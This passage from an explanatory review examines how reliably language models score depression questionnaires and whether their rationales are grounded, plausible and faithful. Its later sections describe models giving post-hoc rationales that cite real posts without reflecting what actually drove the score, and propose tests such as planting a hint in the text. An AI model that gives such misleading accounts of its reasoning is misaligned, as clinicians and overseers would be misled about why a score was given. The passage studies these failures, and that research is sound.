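The 2026 task had 20 personas, and its rules banned direct questions about depression. The table gives some of the leading runs from both years. The 2026 results come from *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*, a paper by one of the 21 teams that completed the task.

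| Team | Total-score closeness | Average error in points | Category agreement | Key symptoms identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025, 12 personas** | | | | |
| SINAI-UJA, run 1 | 93% | 4.4 | 58% | 29% |
| SINAI-UJA, run 0 | 92% | 5.0 | 66% | 21% |
| DS@GT, run 1 | 89% | 6.9 | 50% | 27% |
| **2026, 20 personas** | | | | |
| pjmathematician, run 3 | 92.5% | 4.7 | 55% | 30% |
| DS@GT, run 3 | 90.6% | 5.9 | 55% | 19% |
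| Awakened, run 2 | 88.0% | 7.5 | 50% | 26% |

The best totals are much closer than those for the Reddit volunteers of 2021, where the best run was off by 8.9 points on average. But several of these runs were hardly better at identifying the key symptoms than a system that named four of the 21 BDI-II symptoms at random, which would be expected to find 19% of them. A close total therefore doesn't mean that the system identified the persona's key symptoms. The category figures for 2025 and 2026 may not be comparable, because the organisers used eRisk's severity bands in 2025, while DS@GT's paper gives the manual's bands for 2026.

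SINAI-UJA, the winning team in 2025, used two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy talked to the persona, and the other updated the 21 symptom scores after each exchange (Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues, 2025, *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*). A single model doing both jobs had failed to cover the symptoms consistently. The team needed six or seven messages per conversation, while another team averaged 31 and had larger errors.

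DS@GT's 2026 system also separated interviewing from scoring. For most symptoms that never came up, it could estimate a score from related symptoms that the persona clearly had. But it scored four sensitive items, including suicidal thoughts, as 0 unless the conversation had covered them. A chat can therefore also produce a false 0, especially when the rules discourage asking directly.

A model's success with personas is weak evidence that it would succeed with patients. The instructions for the 2025 personas included a score and a list of symptoms, so the interviewing model had information to draw out. Real people may not have put their symptoms into words, and they may hide them out of shame or fear of the consequences. The interviewing model and the persona have also learned from similar text how a depressed person is supposed to talk, which could make a persona easier to assess than a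 real person.

A persona can also be interviewed repeatedly without remembering earlier sessions. For its 2026 entry, DS@GT held 20 separate interviews with most personas and submitted the three whose totals were closest to the consensus. A patient would remember the earlier interviews and probably wouldn't agree to 20. The repetition was useful because the personas were inconsistent. One persona denied being harder on itself than usual in one session but replied "definitely harder on myself" in another.

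Failures are hard to interpret too. One 2026 persona had a true total of 6, but DS@GT's two configurations scored it 28 and 20. The team attributes such errors to personas that avoid revealing how they are doing. Or the persona may have talked like someone with moderate depression, in which case the interviewer understood it correctly and the simulation was wrong. With a real person, researchers could compare the system's total with a BDI-II the person fills in after the interview.

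## Whether the same text gets the same score twice

In psychological measurement, reliability is how consistent scores are when the person's condition stays the same. Researchers usually check it in three ways, each of which has a counterpart for language models.

| | When people answer or rate | When a model scores a text |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | The same person fills in the form twice | The same model scores the same text again |
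| Inter-rater reliability | Two assessors rate the same patient | Two models, or one model with two prompts, score the same text |
| Internal consistency | Answers to different items rise and fall together from person to person | The model's item scores do the same |

Having a model score the same text twice is only loosely equivalent to measuring test–retest reliability. A person who retakes the BDI-II a week later has to judge their mood again, and it may have changed, whereas a model rescoring a text has exactly the same evidence, which makes the test much easier. A closer equivalent would be to have the model score two samples of the same person's writing from the same fortnight.

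### Repeated runs

Whether a model repeats its scores depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable word. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks others, so the same prompt can produce a score of 1 in one run and 2 in the next.

Ravenda and colleagues used temperature 0, but even that doesn't guarantee identical scores. Small rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can both change the result, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025). In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate 13 features, such as sadness and anxiety, in 200 transcripts of call-centre workers' voice diaries. The model rated each transcript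 five times at temperature 0. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single run averaged 0.94 and ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 across features.

In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested whether three small open models gave the same transcript the same score each time. The 111 participants in Scotland had recorded themselves talking for a minute or two about daily life in lockdown and filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, whose depression score runs from 0 to 21. Each model scored each transcript three times at a temperature of about 0.7. Gemma-2-9B had intraclass correlations (ICCs) of about 0.95 across the repeated scores, and Phi-4 had ICCs of about 0.9. Llama-3.1-8B's ICC for depression fell from 0.82 with human transcripts to 0.38 with automatic transcripts, which had errors in about 10% of the words, while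 the other two models were almost unaffected. A model's repeatability on clean text may therefore not hold for text with errors.

Single answers can also change between runs even when the ICC is high. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored clinical summaries five times. Every ICC was at least 0.88, but kappa for exact agreement between runs ranged from 0.32 to 1.00.

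These figures measure repeatability, not accuracy. A system that answers 1 to every BDI-II item is perfectly repeatable, and a model set to temperature 0 can make the same mistake every time. In Loweimi and colleagues' study, Gemma was the most repeatable model, but its depression scores correlated with people's own scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.56 for Phi-4.

In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-4o scored ten simulated interviews on the 21-item Hamilton scale in three separate sessions. It gave all ten patients a 0 for weight loss, although the correct scores varied. Its arithmetic varied more between sessions, with six wrong totals in the first, four in the second and none in the third. Adding up the items with an ordinary program would prevent those errors.

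### Coherent answers from one general impression

A model's 21 item scores can be highly consistent with each other even if it has not distinguished the symptoms at all. Suppose it forms an overall impression of each person and gives every item the same score, all 1s for one person and all 2s for another. If each item has variance v, the total has variance 21² × v = 441v, and Cronbach's alpha is

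α = 21/20 × (1 − 21v/441v) = 21/20 × 20/21 = 1.

That is higher than the 0.92 the BDI-II manual reports for outpatients.

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tested whether internal consistency indicates accuracy. The study combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each scored the same 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews on the PHQ-8, and Lin compared the scores with the participants' own answers. The median alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.91. Across raters, alpha correlated at only 0.02 with the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores separate people above and below the cut-off of 10.

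Among different set-ups of the same model, the correlation was 0.51, so a low alpha can still be a warning sign. Agreement between differently worded prompts was a better indicator, with a correlation of 0.71 across raters. But choosing the set-up with the highest agreement worked no better than using the questionnaire's own wording and asking for a digit.

### Changing the model or the prompt

In Lin's data, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in total scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. The table shows medians over each model's 80 set-ups for five of the models. Of the participants, 30% had actually reached the cut-off.

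| Model | AUC | Share of people flagged | Average error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.85 | 33% | 0.7 points too high |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 24% | 0.4 points too low |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 67% | 5.0 points too high |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.81 | 14% | 0.8 points too low |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 85% | 6.0 points too high |

The last three models rank people about equally well, but one flags 14% of people and another flags 85%. On average, two randomly chosen raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 made opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants.

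Some of this variation comes from including very small models and odd answer formats, but disagreement was still 31% among 44 more conventional set-ups. The models Lin tested had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Larger models ranked people better, so today's leading models may disagree less, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

Human raters also disagree. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), experts interviewed simulated patients, and their scores had an ICC of 0.90 for the MADRS total and between 0.63 and 0.98 for the items the study highlights. No clinicians rated Lin's transcripts, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed more than the models did.

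Seemingly trivial changes to the prompt can have large effects. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by 21 percentage points for the typical model and by 85 points for one model. Telling the model to rate as an experienced psychiatrist had a smaller effect, changing a median of 7% of decisions.

Studies of other scales and languages had similar results. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025) reports that, in early tests, seemingly harmless changes of wording could strongly affect scores on a psychiatric rating scale. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models underestimated the severity of depression more often with Chinese prompts than with English ones.

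Item order could also affect the scores in systems that score all the items in one chat, such as Aragón and colleagues'. Lin's models scored each item separately, so order could not affect their scores.

Some instructions are meant to change the scores. Wang and colleagues, for example, told their models to prefer minor diagnoses. All eight of their published runs used this instruction, so the runs don't show how much it lowered the scores.

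The closest measured comparison is Lin's instruction to rate only symptoms the person explicitly reported and to score the rest as absent. Adding this single sentence to the prompt lowered the share of people who screened positive by a median of 27 percentage points.

### Changing the retriever and losing the model

When a system scores a Reddit history, the result can also vary with the encoder that selects the posts. In Ravenda and colleagues' tests on the 2020 data, changing only the encoder raised the number of people whose category Claude matched from 23 to 30 of 70 (32.86% to 42.86%). Exact agreement on individual items barely changed, but the average error in the total score fell from 11.6 to 10.0 points.

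At least seven people's results must have changed between the two versions. As many as 53 could have changed if the versions gave correct results for entirely different people.

When Xu and colleagues reran the method in 2026, the original Claude model had been retired, so they replaced it with five others. They call the retired model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Ravenda and colleagues call it Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their paper. The table compares the results on the 2020 data, using the BDI-II manual's severity bands.

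| Model | Exact agreement | Average error in the total | Category agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first encoder | 41.90% | 11.6 points | 50.00% |
| Claude, second encoder | 41.77% | 10.0 points | 54.29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 12.7 points | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.95% | 15.7 points | 22.86% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.22% | 15.1 points | 22.86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.50% | 14.7 points | 24.29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.13% | 11.3 points | 35.71% |

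Gemini and Kimi matched almost as many answers as Claude but put fewer than half as many people in the right band. The smallest model got the fewest answers right but had a smaller total error than the other replacements. As on the 2021 data, how high or low a model scored overall affected the totals more than the individual answers.

The comparison isn't exact, since Xu and colleagues may have used a different encoder. But it shows that a retrieval method's accuracy with one model can't be assumed to hold with a new one. When a provider retires a model, researchers can no longer check the old result or apply the same system to new people. They can avoid this by using an open model and keeping a copy.

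### What the error means for one person

The standard error of measurement (SEM) converts a reliability coefficient into points on the scale:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r),

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores in a group and r is their reliability. For the BDI-II, a reliability of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 12 give 12 × √0.07, or about 3.2 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of scores will be within 6 points of the person's average over many hypothetical repetitions.

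Both scores in a comparison contain error, so the standard error of their difference is √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 8.8, so one person's total would have to change by about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

A similar calculation from Lin's results for the 24-point PHQ-8 gives an error variance of about 20.7 and an SEM of about 4.5 points if any of the models and prompts might produce a given score. If the model and prompt were chosen at random each time, a person's score would have to change by nearly 13 points, more than half the scale, to distinguish a real change from measurement error.

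Part of that error is each set-up's tendency to score everyone high or low. Removing it leaves an error variance of about 4.8, which comes from set-ups disagreeing about particular people. The SEM is then 2.2 points, and a change in a person's score would have to exceed about 6 points to be distinguishable from measurement error.

Switching models between two assessments could therefore make someone appear to have recovered. Based on the typical errors in the table of Lin's models, a person who scores 14 with Qwen2.5 7B would score about 8 with gpt-oss 20B, which is below the cut-off, even if their symptoms hadn't changed.

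If the model and the rest of the set-up stay the same, most of these differences cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining error comes from variation between runs and from what the person happens to talk about that day. Lin's study had only one interview per person, so it can't be used to estimate how much error comes from what the person talks about.

### Making the scores more stable

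The simplest remedy is to keep the system unchanged, including the software around the model. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software, a median of 21% of screening decisions changed. Lin recommends treating the system as a new instrument after any such change and validating it again.

Clinical studies take similar precautions with human raters. In *ADAPTS* (2026), Hamilton raters had to reach an ICC of 0.8 before the study and then attended weekly calibration sessions, because a rater's standards can drift. A model's provider can also change how the model scores, which would affect every patient at once.

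A fixed model can follow changes within one person. Over 15 days, the negative emotion that GPT-5.2 found in the call-centre workers' diaries rose and fell with their own stress ratings. This was a favourable test because two of the three daily prompts asked the workers to describe their stress.

Averaging repeated runs removes the variation between them, but the model's usual score may still be wrong. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), ICCs for several measures were already between 0.93 and 0.99, and averaging four runs raised them to above 0.999.

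Averaging different models helps more, because some of their errors cancel. Lin measured this with a dependability coefficient, the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between people. The coefficient was 0.11 for a single set-up and 0.55 for an average over 11 models, five wordings, three answer formats and two versions of the transcript. Averaging over all of these takes a lot of computation, and the coefficient is still well below Lin's benchmark of 0.80.

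Calibrating on local data corrects scores that are too high or too low overall. Lin used the questionnaires of 40 participants to set a new cut-off for each rater so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. On the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%.

These gains are less impressive because labelling everyone as below the cut-off would have been right for about 70% of the participants. The new cut-offs also lowered the median share of positive cases detected from 83% to 56%. A different rule, designed to detect at least 80% of positive cases, detected 78% but was only 68% accurate.

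Calibration may not carry over to a new setting either. Lin took each rater's average error from the first set of interviews and subtracted it from the scores in 86 new interviews, which used an automatic interviewer and automatic transcripts. This overcorrected the scores, and the typical rater flagged 23% of people when 34% had reached the cut-off.

A clinician's earlier rating may be the most useful way to calibrate a model that follows one person over time. Chen and colleagues had o3-mini estimate the current symptoms of 153 people at high risk of schizophrenia on the 24-item Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale. Repeating the clinician's previous score gave a typical error of 7.2 points, and the model did worse than that when it received only the current interview. When it also received the previous interview and its score, its typical error fell to 6.3 points.

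## How rationales are written and checked against the text

Many systems return each score with a rationale that explains it in ordinary language. A language model can write a fluent rationale for almost any score, including a wrong one, so someone has to check the rationale as well as the score.

### Forms of rationale

Rationales take four main forms. The table shows invented examples for the earlier post "I'm exhausted by lunchtime. I've had to give up football and choir."

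| Form | Example for the fatigue item |
|---|---|
| Quoted evidence | "I've had to give up football and choir." |
| Explanation after the score | Score: 2. The user is tired enough to have dropped two regular activities. |
| Reasoning before the score | The user is exhausted by midday and has dropped two activities, but still seems to manage most others. Score: 2. |
| Simulated self-report | Score: 2. "I'm too tired for a lot of what I used to do." |

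In *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) told chat models to act as expert annotators and decide whether a post gave information about its writer's depressive symptoms. If it did, the model had to copy out one excerpt that supported the decision. They also trained smaller models on posts in which annotators had marked the evidence. Both kinds of model explained only positive decisions, because a post with no sign of a symptom usually has nothing to quote. In a questionnaire, the same approach would leave most scores of 0 without a rationale, including any mistaken 0 for suicidal thoughts.

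Wang and colleagues' prompt ends where the score belongs, so the model has to write the score before the explanation. In *Read, Diagnose and Chat*, Qin, Lan and colleagues (2023) present a system that uses the DSM-5 criteria to label Twitter and Weibo users as depressed or not. Their template also puts the answer before the explanation, although they call their method "chain of thought", which usually means reasoning step by step before answering.

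In *Hacia la interpretabilidad de la detección anticipada de riesgos de depresión*, Thompson, Sapino and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Pro reason through a user's Spanish-language Telegram posts before deciding whether the user was depressed. The prompt told the model to extract relevant posts, link them to BDI symptoms, keep the strongest and write a short conclusion. It also included examples that a psychologist had worked through in the same way.

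Asking a model to reason step by step before it gives a score doesn't reliably make the score more accurate. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from recorded interviews. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and made others worse.

The simulated self-report comes from UMer, the system that first writes a profile of the user. Xu and colleagues prompt the model to simulate the user's likely choice and not to act like a clinician. The model returns a score, short notes on direct and indirect evidence, a phrase about how the user would rate themselves, and the ID numbers of the supporting posts. Readers can look up the posts, but the self-rating phrase is riskier because they could mistake it for something the user wrote.

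### Three explanations for one appetite score

Wang and colleagues print three models' rationales for one user's score on the appetite item. In posts that the researchers reworded for privacy, the user says they have to set alerts to eat at certain times, have had stomach flu with days of vomiting, and have constant digestive problems. Their weight fluctuates, which they attribute to severe inflammation and to mental health issues that cause memory loss. They never write that they feel more or less hungry than usual.

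All three models gave a score of 2, which on the form means an appetite much smaller or much larger than before. A score of 1 means somewhat smaller or larger. The table compares the main reasons they gave with the text.

| Reason | Models | Is it in the posts? | Is it about appetite? | Does it support 2 over 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts to eat | All three | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Stomach flu | Llama 2, Neural-chat | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, while the flu lasts |
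| Fluctuating weight | Llama 2, Neural-chat | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| No significant weight change | SUS-Chat | Doubtful | Indirectly | No |

The alerts do appear in the user's text, but it is unclear what they indicate. The user mentions memory loss just before them, so the user may just forget meals. Neural-chat's rationale also includes the memory loss, but treats it as a possible influence on appetite.

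The flu is better evidence, since few people eat normally while vomiting. But it may have lasted only a few days, and the prompt ran the posts together without dates, so the model could not determine whether the user was ill around the time they filled in the form.

SUS-Chat's rationale is the only one that compares 2 with another score. It gives no higher score because the user mentions no significant weight loss or gain. This leaves out the user's fluctuating weight, and the appetite item doesn't ask about weight anyway. Even if the reasoning were sound, it would only rule out a 3 and wouldn't explain why 2 fits better than 1.

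The three models therefore agreed on a score that none of them justified. The score could still be right, but readers can't check it because Wang and colleagues don't give the user's own answer for this item. They warn that the explanations are "not necessarily factual" and leave expert evaluation for later work.

### Grounding and plausibility

A rationale is grounded if what it cites is in the person's text and is about that person. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. A rationale can have either property without the other. "The user says they have lost their appetite" would be a plausible reason for a 2 in the appetite example, but it isn't grounded because the user never says so. "The user recommends coriander as a snack" is grounded because the user does so in one of the posts, but it is a poor reason for any score.

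A rationale can have both properties without establishing which score is correct. In the earlier loss-of-pleasure example, adaptive retrieval and UMer used the same posts to give plausible reasons for different scores.

The simplest test of grounding, used in SREE, is to have a program search the text for the quoted words. Bao and colleagues (2023) found that all but 1.5% of GPT-3.5's excerpts matched the post exactly, but the excerpts often differed from the passages annotators had marked. In a word-by-word comparison with those passages, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.19, while the best trained model reached 0.50. Part of the shortfall may come from long posts in which annotators marked one sentence when others would have served equally well.

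Exact matching can also reject harmless changes in wording. Llama 2's appetite rationale has "weight fluctuations" in quotation marks, although the user wrote that their weight fluctuates. People make similar mistakes when they mark evidence. In *Beyond Risk Prediction*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had to correct 28 human annotations that paraphrased the post or didn't match it, in a set of 1,635 posts from a competition on explaining suicide risk.

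A quotation can match the text exactly and still mislead if it is about someone else. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies four further tests to evidence from interviews. The evidence must be about the participant, the period the questionnaire covers and the right symptom, and the participant must not later take it back. For sleep problems, "My mother can't sleep at all" fails because it is about another person, and "I had terrible insomnia in college" fails because it was too long ago. "I haven't been sleeping well this week" passes, unless the speaker then adds "Well, actually I meant last month".

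### Correct scores without enough evidence

*EviDial* applied these tests to 2,744 participant-symptom pairs. Only 17% of the pairs had enough evidence in the transcript to show whether the symptom was present. The share was 74% in a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews scored on the Hamilton scale, but 2% in E-DAIC, where participants had filled in the PHQ-8 themselves. The Hamilton interviews probably had a higher share because clinicians use such interviews to ask about symptoms, although the two sets also differ in language and preparation.

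Models often gave the right answer without sufficient evidence for it. On a sample of 87 pairs, three models each judged 52 correctly when asked directly whether the symptom was present. All three were right about the same 42 pairs, but only eight of those had sufficient evidence for the answer. Across the three models and four kinds of prompt, including one that required a decisive quotation from the participant, 69% to 97% of correct answers lacked sufficient evidence.

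These percentages depend on a strict standard. To show that a symptom is absent, the interview has to rule out every part of it. No pair met that condition, so every correct "absent" rating counted as unsupported. The standard doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because 76% of the pairs in which the symptom was officially present also lacked sufficient evidence.

Language models also judged whether the interviews contained enough evidence to determine the scores. The researchers found that these models' judgments were less independent than their high agreement suggested, but a blinded check by people supported the main finding. If that finding is roughly right, a system that writes a rationale for every score will often have to overstate the evidence, even when the score is correct, because an accurate rationale would have to include that the interview didn't settle the score.

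### Finding evidence for a known risk level

In the 2024 shared task of CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, 15 teams competed to find evidence of suicide risk in Reddit posts. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the data, which covered 125 users and 162 posts from a forum about suicide. Experts had already rated each user's risk as low, moderate or severe. The teams received these ratings and had to highlight the phrases that supported them, then summarise the evidence.

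Two graduate students in clinical psychology had marked the reference phrases. The main measure was how much of their evidence a system found:

Recall = (1/|E|) × Σ_{e ∈ E} max_{h ∈ H} R(e, h).

E is the set of phrases the students marked for a user, and H is the set the system highlighted. For each marked phrase e, the formula takes its similarity to the closest highlighted phrase h, then averages these values. The similarity R comes from BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words, so a paraphrase can score almost as well as an exact quotation. A high recall is therefore weak evidence that the quoted words are in the post.

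A system can also raise its recall by highlighting more text. The organisers calculated a second version of recall that lowers the score when a system highlights more words than the students did, and this changed the teams' ranking considerably.

| Team | Recall | Recall adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| SophiaADS | 0.944 | 0.489 |
| MHNLP | 0.910 | 0.197 |
| SCALAR-NITK | 0.886 | 0.784 |

SophiaADS had the highest recall. SCALAR-NITK ranked twelfth on recall but first after the adjustment. MHNLP's figures suggest that it highlighted four to five times as much text as the students. A clinician who had to read that much would save little time.

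The measure for summaries is weaker still. A language model estimated how likely each sentence of a system's summary was to contradict the sentences in the students' summary, and a low probability gave a high consistency score. The teams' best runs scored between 0.873 and 0.979. But an invented detail lowers the score little or not at all if the students' summary doesn't cover it, because there is nothing for it to contradict. The measure also doesn't compare the system's summary with the posts.

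Several teams took their own steps to keep the output faithful to users' posts, because their models sometimes corrected typing errors or made up text. Most matched the output to the original posts afterwards, and two used a formal grammar to restrict what the model could write.

The teams knew the expert rating, so the task tested how well a system can support a conclusion that is probably right. A questionnaire system chooses its own score, so it could use the same skill to support a wrong one. Chim and colleagues caution that the evidence and summaries do not explain a person's suicide risk. Precision, which measures how closely the highlighted phrases matched the students', was lower for users at lower risk, who may express it more subtly.

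Making the evidence depend on the predicted level can also hide mistakes. Hu and colleagues' system returns no evidence when it puts a post in the lowest of four risk categories. In cross-validation, 37 of the 550 posts it put there belonged in a higher category. A reader would see no evidence for those 37 posts and might conclude that there was none.

### Ratings that leave the rationale untested

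Xu and colleagues had three annotators rate UMer's user profiles from 1 to 5, but nobody rated its rationales. The profiles averaged 4.53 for factual accuracy, 4.02 for completeness and 4.14 for the reasonableness of subjective descriptions. An accurate profile may help the model, but these ratings don't show whether the model's reason for a sleep score cites the right posts. The paper also describes the annotators as judging each profile against the profile itself, so it is unclear whether they read the posts at all.

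Xu and colleagues counted annotators as agreeing if their ratings were no more than one point apart. By this rule, the annotators agreed on 73% to 88% of ratings, depending on the question. The rule is very lenient, since annotators who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would agree 100% of the time. Because the average ratings were above 4, the reported agreement is weak evidence that the annotators could tell a good profile from a poor one.

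In a separate check of UMer's rationales, GPT-4o sorted them by whether they relied mainly on the retrieved posts, on the profile or on both. It was not asked whether the posts supported the score. Many rationales combined the two sources, and those that relied on one tended to rely on the profile. Xu and colleagues see this as a strength, because the profile can fill gaps in the posts. It is also a reason for concern about grounding, because the profile is the model's own summary rather than the user's writing.

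### What experts made of the rationales

Bao and colleagues had two psychologists and a speech therapist rate 209 excerpts chosen by one of their trained models. The three accepted 73%, 53% and 77% of the excerpts as relevant. All three accepted 86 excerpts and all three rejected 25, so they disagreed on almost half. On average, pairs of raters agreed on 69% of the excerpts. Given how often each rater accepted an excerpt, they would have agreed on about 55% by chance, so the average kappa is only about 0.3.

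Even this was a fairly easy test for the model. The 209 excerpts came from posts it had correctly identified as showing a symptom, so the experts saw none of the reasons it gave when it wrongly reported one. An excerpt also counted as relevant if it gave information about any depressive symptom, so the experts did not have to decide whether it supported a particular score.

Thompson and colleagues examined the rationales Gemini gave for its wrong answers. Gemini correctly classified 125 of 149 users, wrongly labelled 19 as depressed and missed five who were. In the rationales for the false alarms, a psychologist found incomplete reasoning, misjudged severity and symptoms that the user didn't have. Some of these users had recovered from depression and were now helping others, so their posts mentioned it often. Thompson and colleagues don't report how many rationales had each fault. The psychologist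 could also see whether each prediction was right while reading its rationale, which may have made the rationales for correct predictions look better.

In *MLlm-DR* (2025), three assessors with mental-health backgrounds reviewed 100 samples of a system's depression scores and rationales, which were based on recorded interviews. They fully agreed with 77% of the rationales on CMDC, a Chinese dataset, and 64% on E-DAIC. The system's scores matched their own in 87% of cases on CMDC and 73% on E-DAIC. They therefore agreed with the score but not fully with the rationale in at least 10% of cases on CMDC and 9% on E-DAIC. On E-DAIC, the assessors' scores were slightly less accurate than the system's, so their approval of a rationale doesn't establish that the score is right.

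Psychiatrists can find a prediction convincing even when it contradicts the questionnaire. In *DepressLLM* (2025), two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which a model's high-confidence prediction contradicted the person's PHQ-9 result. Both agreed with the prediction in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other on the other four. The psychiatrists suggested that some people had limited awareness of their own emotions and had answered the questionnaire inaccurately.

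They may have been right, but they also commented on the model's reasoning, so its explanations could have influenced them. A better test would have psychiatrists judge the text before seeing any prediction. Researchers could also give them two rationales, one for the model's answer and one for the person's own answer, without saying which is which.

Experts may find it even harder to judge whether a reason justifies a particular level. In Kaliosis and colleagues' PTSD study, two experts estimated severity from 187 of the interviews. Models given detailed definitions and context agreed with participants' own scores more closely than the experts did. Readers of the appetite rationales could easily confirm that the user sets alerts to eat but still disagree about whether that deserves a 1 or a 2.

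## Whether a rationale shows why the model chose the score

A rationale can cite real posts and convince every expert who reads it without describing what led the model to its score. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as how truthfully an explanation reflects the model's internal reasoning.

Suppose a model gives someone a 2 for fatigue and cites their post about giving up football and choir. The post is real and fits the wording of option 2, but the model would have given a 2 without it because the rest of the history is so gloomy. The rationale is then grounded and plausible but unfaithful. The faithful reason would be that the posts are gloomy overall, though few experts would accept that as evidence of fatigue.

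SREE's scoring model tended to give higher scores when it received more phrases for an item. A rationale that quotes two of those phrases would not show that their number affected the score.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc rationalization" for reasons a model constructs after reaching an answer. Some mental-health papers use "faithfulness" in another sense. In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025), for example, it means how well an explanation matches clinical reasoning, which is closer to plausibility.

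### What the sufficiency test measures

Wang and colleagues ran one automatic test on their explanations. It measures sufficiency, or how well the score can be recovered from the explanation alone. They trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to predict scores from the explanations for the 90 people in the training data. On explanations for the 80 people from 2021, it predicted the score correctly 80.77% of the time.

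The test may have been too easy. Wang and colleagues print three explanations, and all three state the score, as in "a level of 2 is appropriate". The paper doesn't describe removing such statements, and if they stayed in, BERT could often get the score from them directly. The paper also doesn't give the share of explanations that came with each score, so we can't tell how well BERT would have done by always guessing the most common score.

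Deleting the numbers would not solve the problem. The model writes the explanation after the score, so words such as "mild" or "significant" will tend to match the score however the model arrived at it. Wang and colleagues adapted the test from a method called FRESH, in which a classifier sees only an extracted passage and makes the actual prediction from it. By contrast, the explanation in their system can't have influenced the score, because the score came first.

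A sufficient explanation can also support a wrong score. Wang and colleagues' best run matched 37.32% of people's own answers. If BERT recovered 80.77% of the model's scores from the explanations, at least 43% of the explanations must have led it to a score that the person had not chosen.

### Changing the text and scoring it again

A more direct test is to change the model's input and check whether the score responds as the rationale implies. The table shows four versions of the fatigue example.

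| Change | Example | What a faithful rationale predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the cited evidence | Remove the football post | The score falls |
| Add a contrary statement | "I'm back at football and have plenty of energy." | The score falls, and the new rationale mentions the statement |
| Change an irrelevant detail | Turn "as a mother" into "as a father" | The score stays the same |
| Plant a hint | "Hint: the correct score is 3." | The score stays the same, or the new rationale mentions the hint |

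Scores can vary between runs, so researchers should first rescore the unchanged text several times. They should also delete an uncited post of similar length to see how much the score changes when any post is removed. Even then, if the score stays the same after the cited post is deleted, that doesn't prove the rationale was unfaithful, because another post, such as the one about needing a nap, may support the same score.

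*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises two further objections to such tests. A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, and an edited text may be so unnatural that the model behaves oddly. The first is less damaging because, as the paper acknowledges, a rationale is unfaithful if the model ignored the evidence it cites. The second is a good reason to keep the edits realistic.

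The papers on BDI-II systems discussed so far report none of these tests on their rationales. The closest evidence from depression assessment is in *EviDial*, where Xu and colleagues made controlled edits to interviews, such as adding a denial or attributing a symptom to someone else. Human annotators correctly identified how the edits had changed the evidence in 80% to 92% of cases, while individual language models did so in 4% to 28%. After a denial was added, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified in 10 of 16 valid answers that the text now showed the symptom to be absent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none of five.

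These models were judging the evidence rather than scoring symptoms, and the numbers for single edits are small. But the result makes the test with a contrary statement harder to interpret. If the score doesn't change when the statement is added, the model may have misread the statement, which is a different fault from giving an unfaithful reason.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a way to measure faithfulness more precisely. Another model changes one concept in a question, and researchers compare how much that concept affects the answers with how often the explanations mention it. On one medical exam question, the patient's mental status on arrival had a relatively large effect on two models' answers, but their explanations often left it out.

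### Influences that rationales leave out

Gender and race can affect a model's judgement of depression. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and replaced the gendered words with neutral ones. They then used activation patching, which copies some of the numbers a model computes for one text into its processing of another. Copying numbers from "The patient is Male" made the model treat the patient as a man, even though the text of the summary stayed the same.

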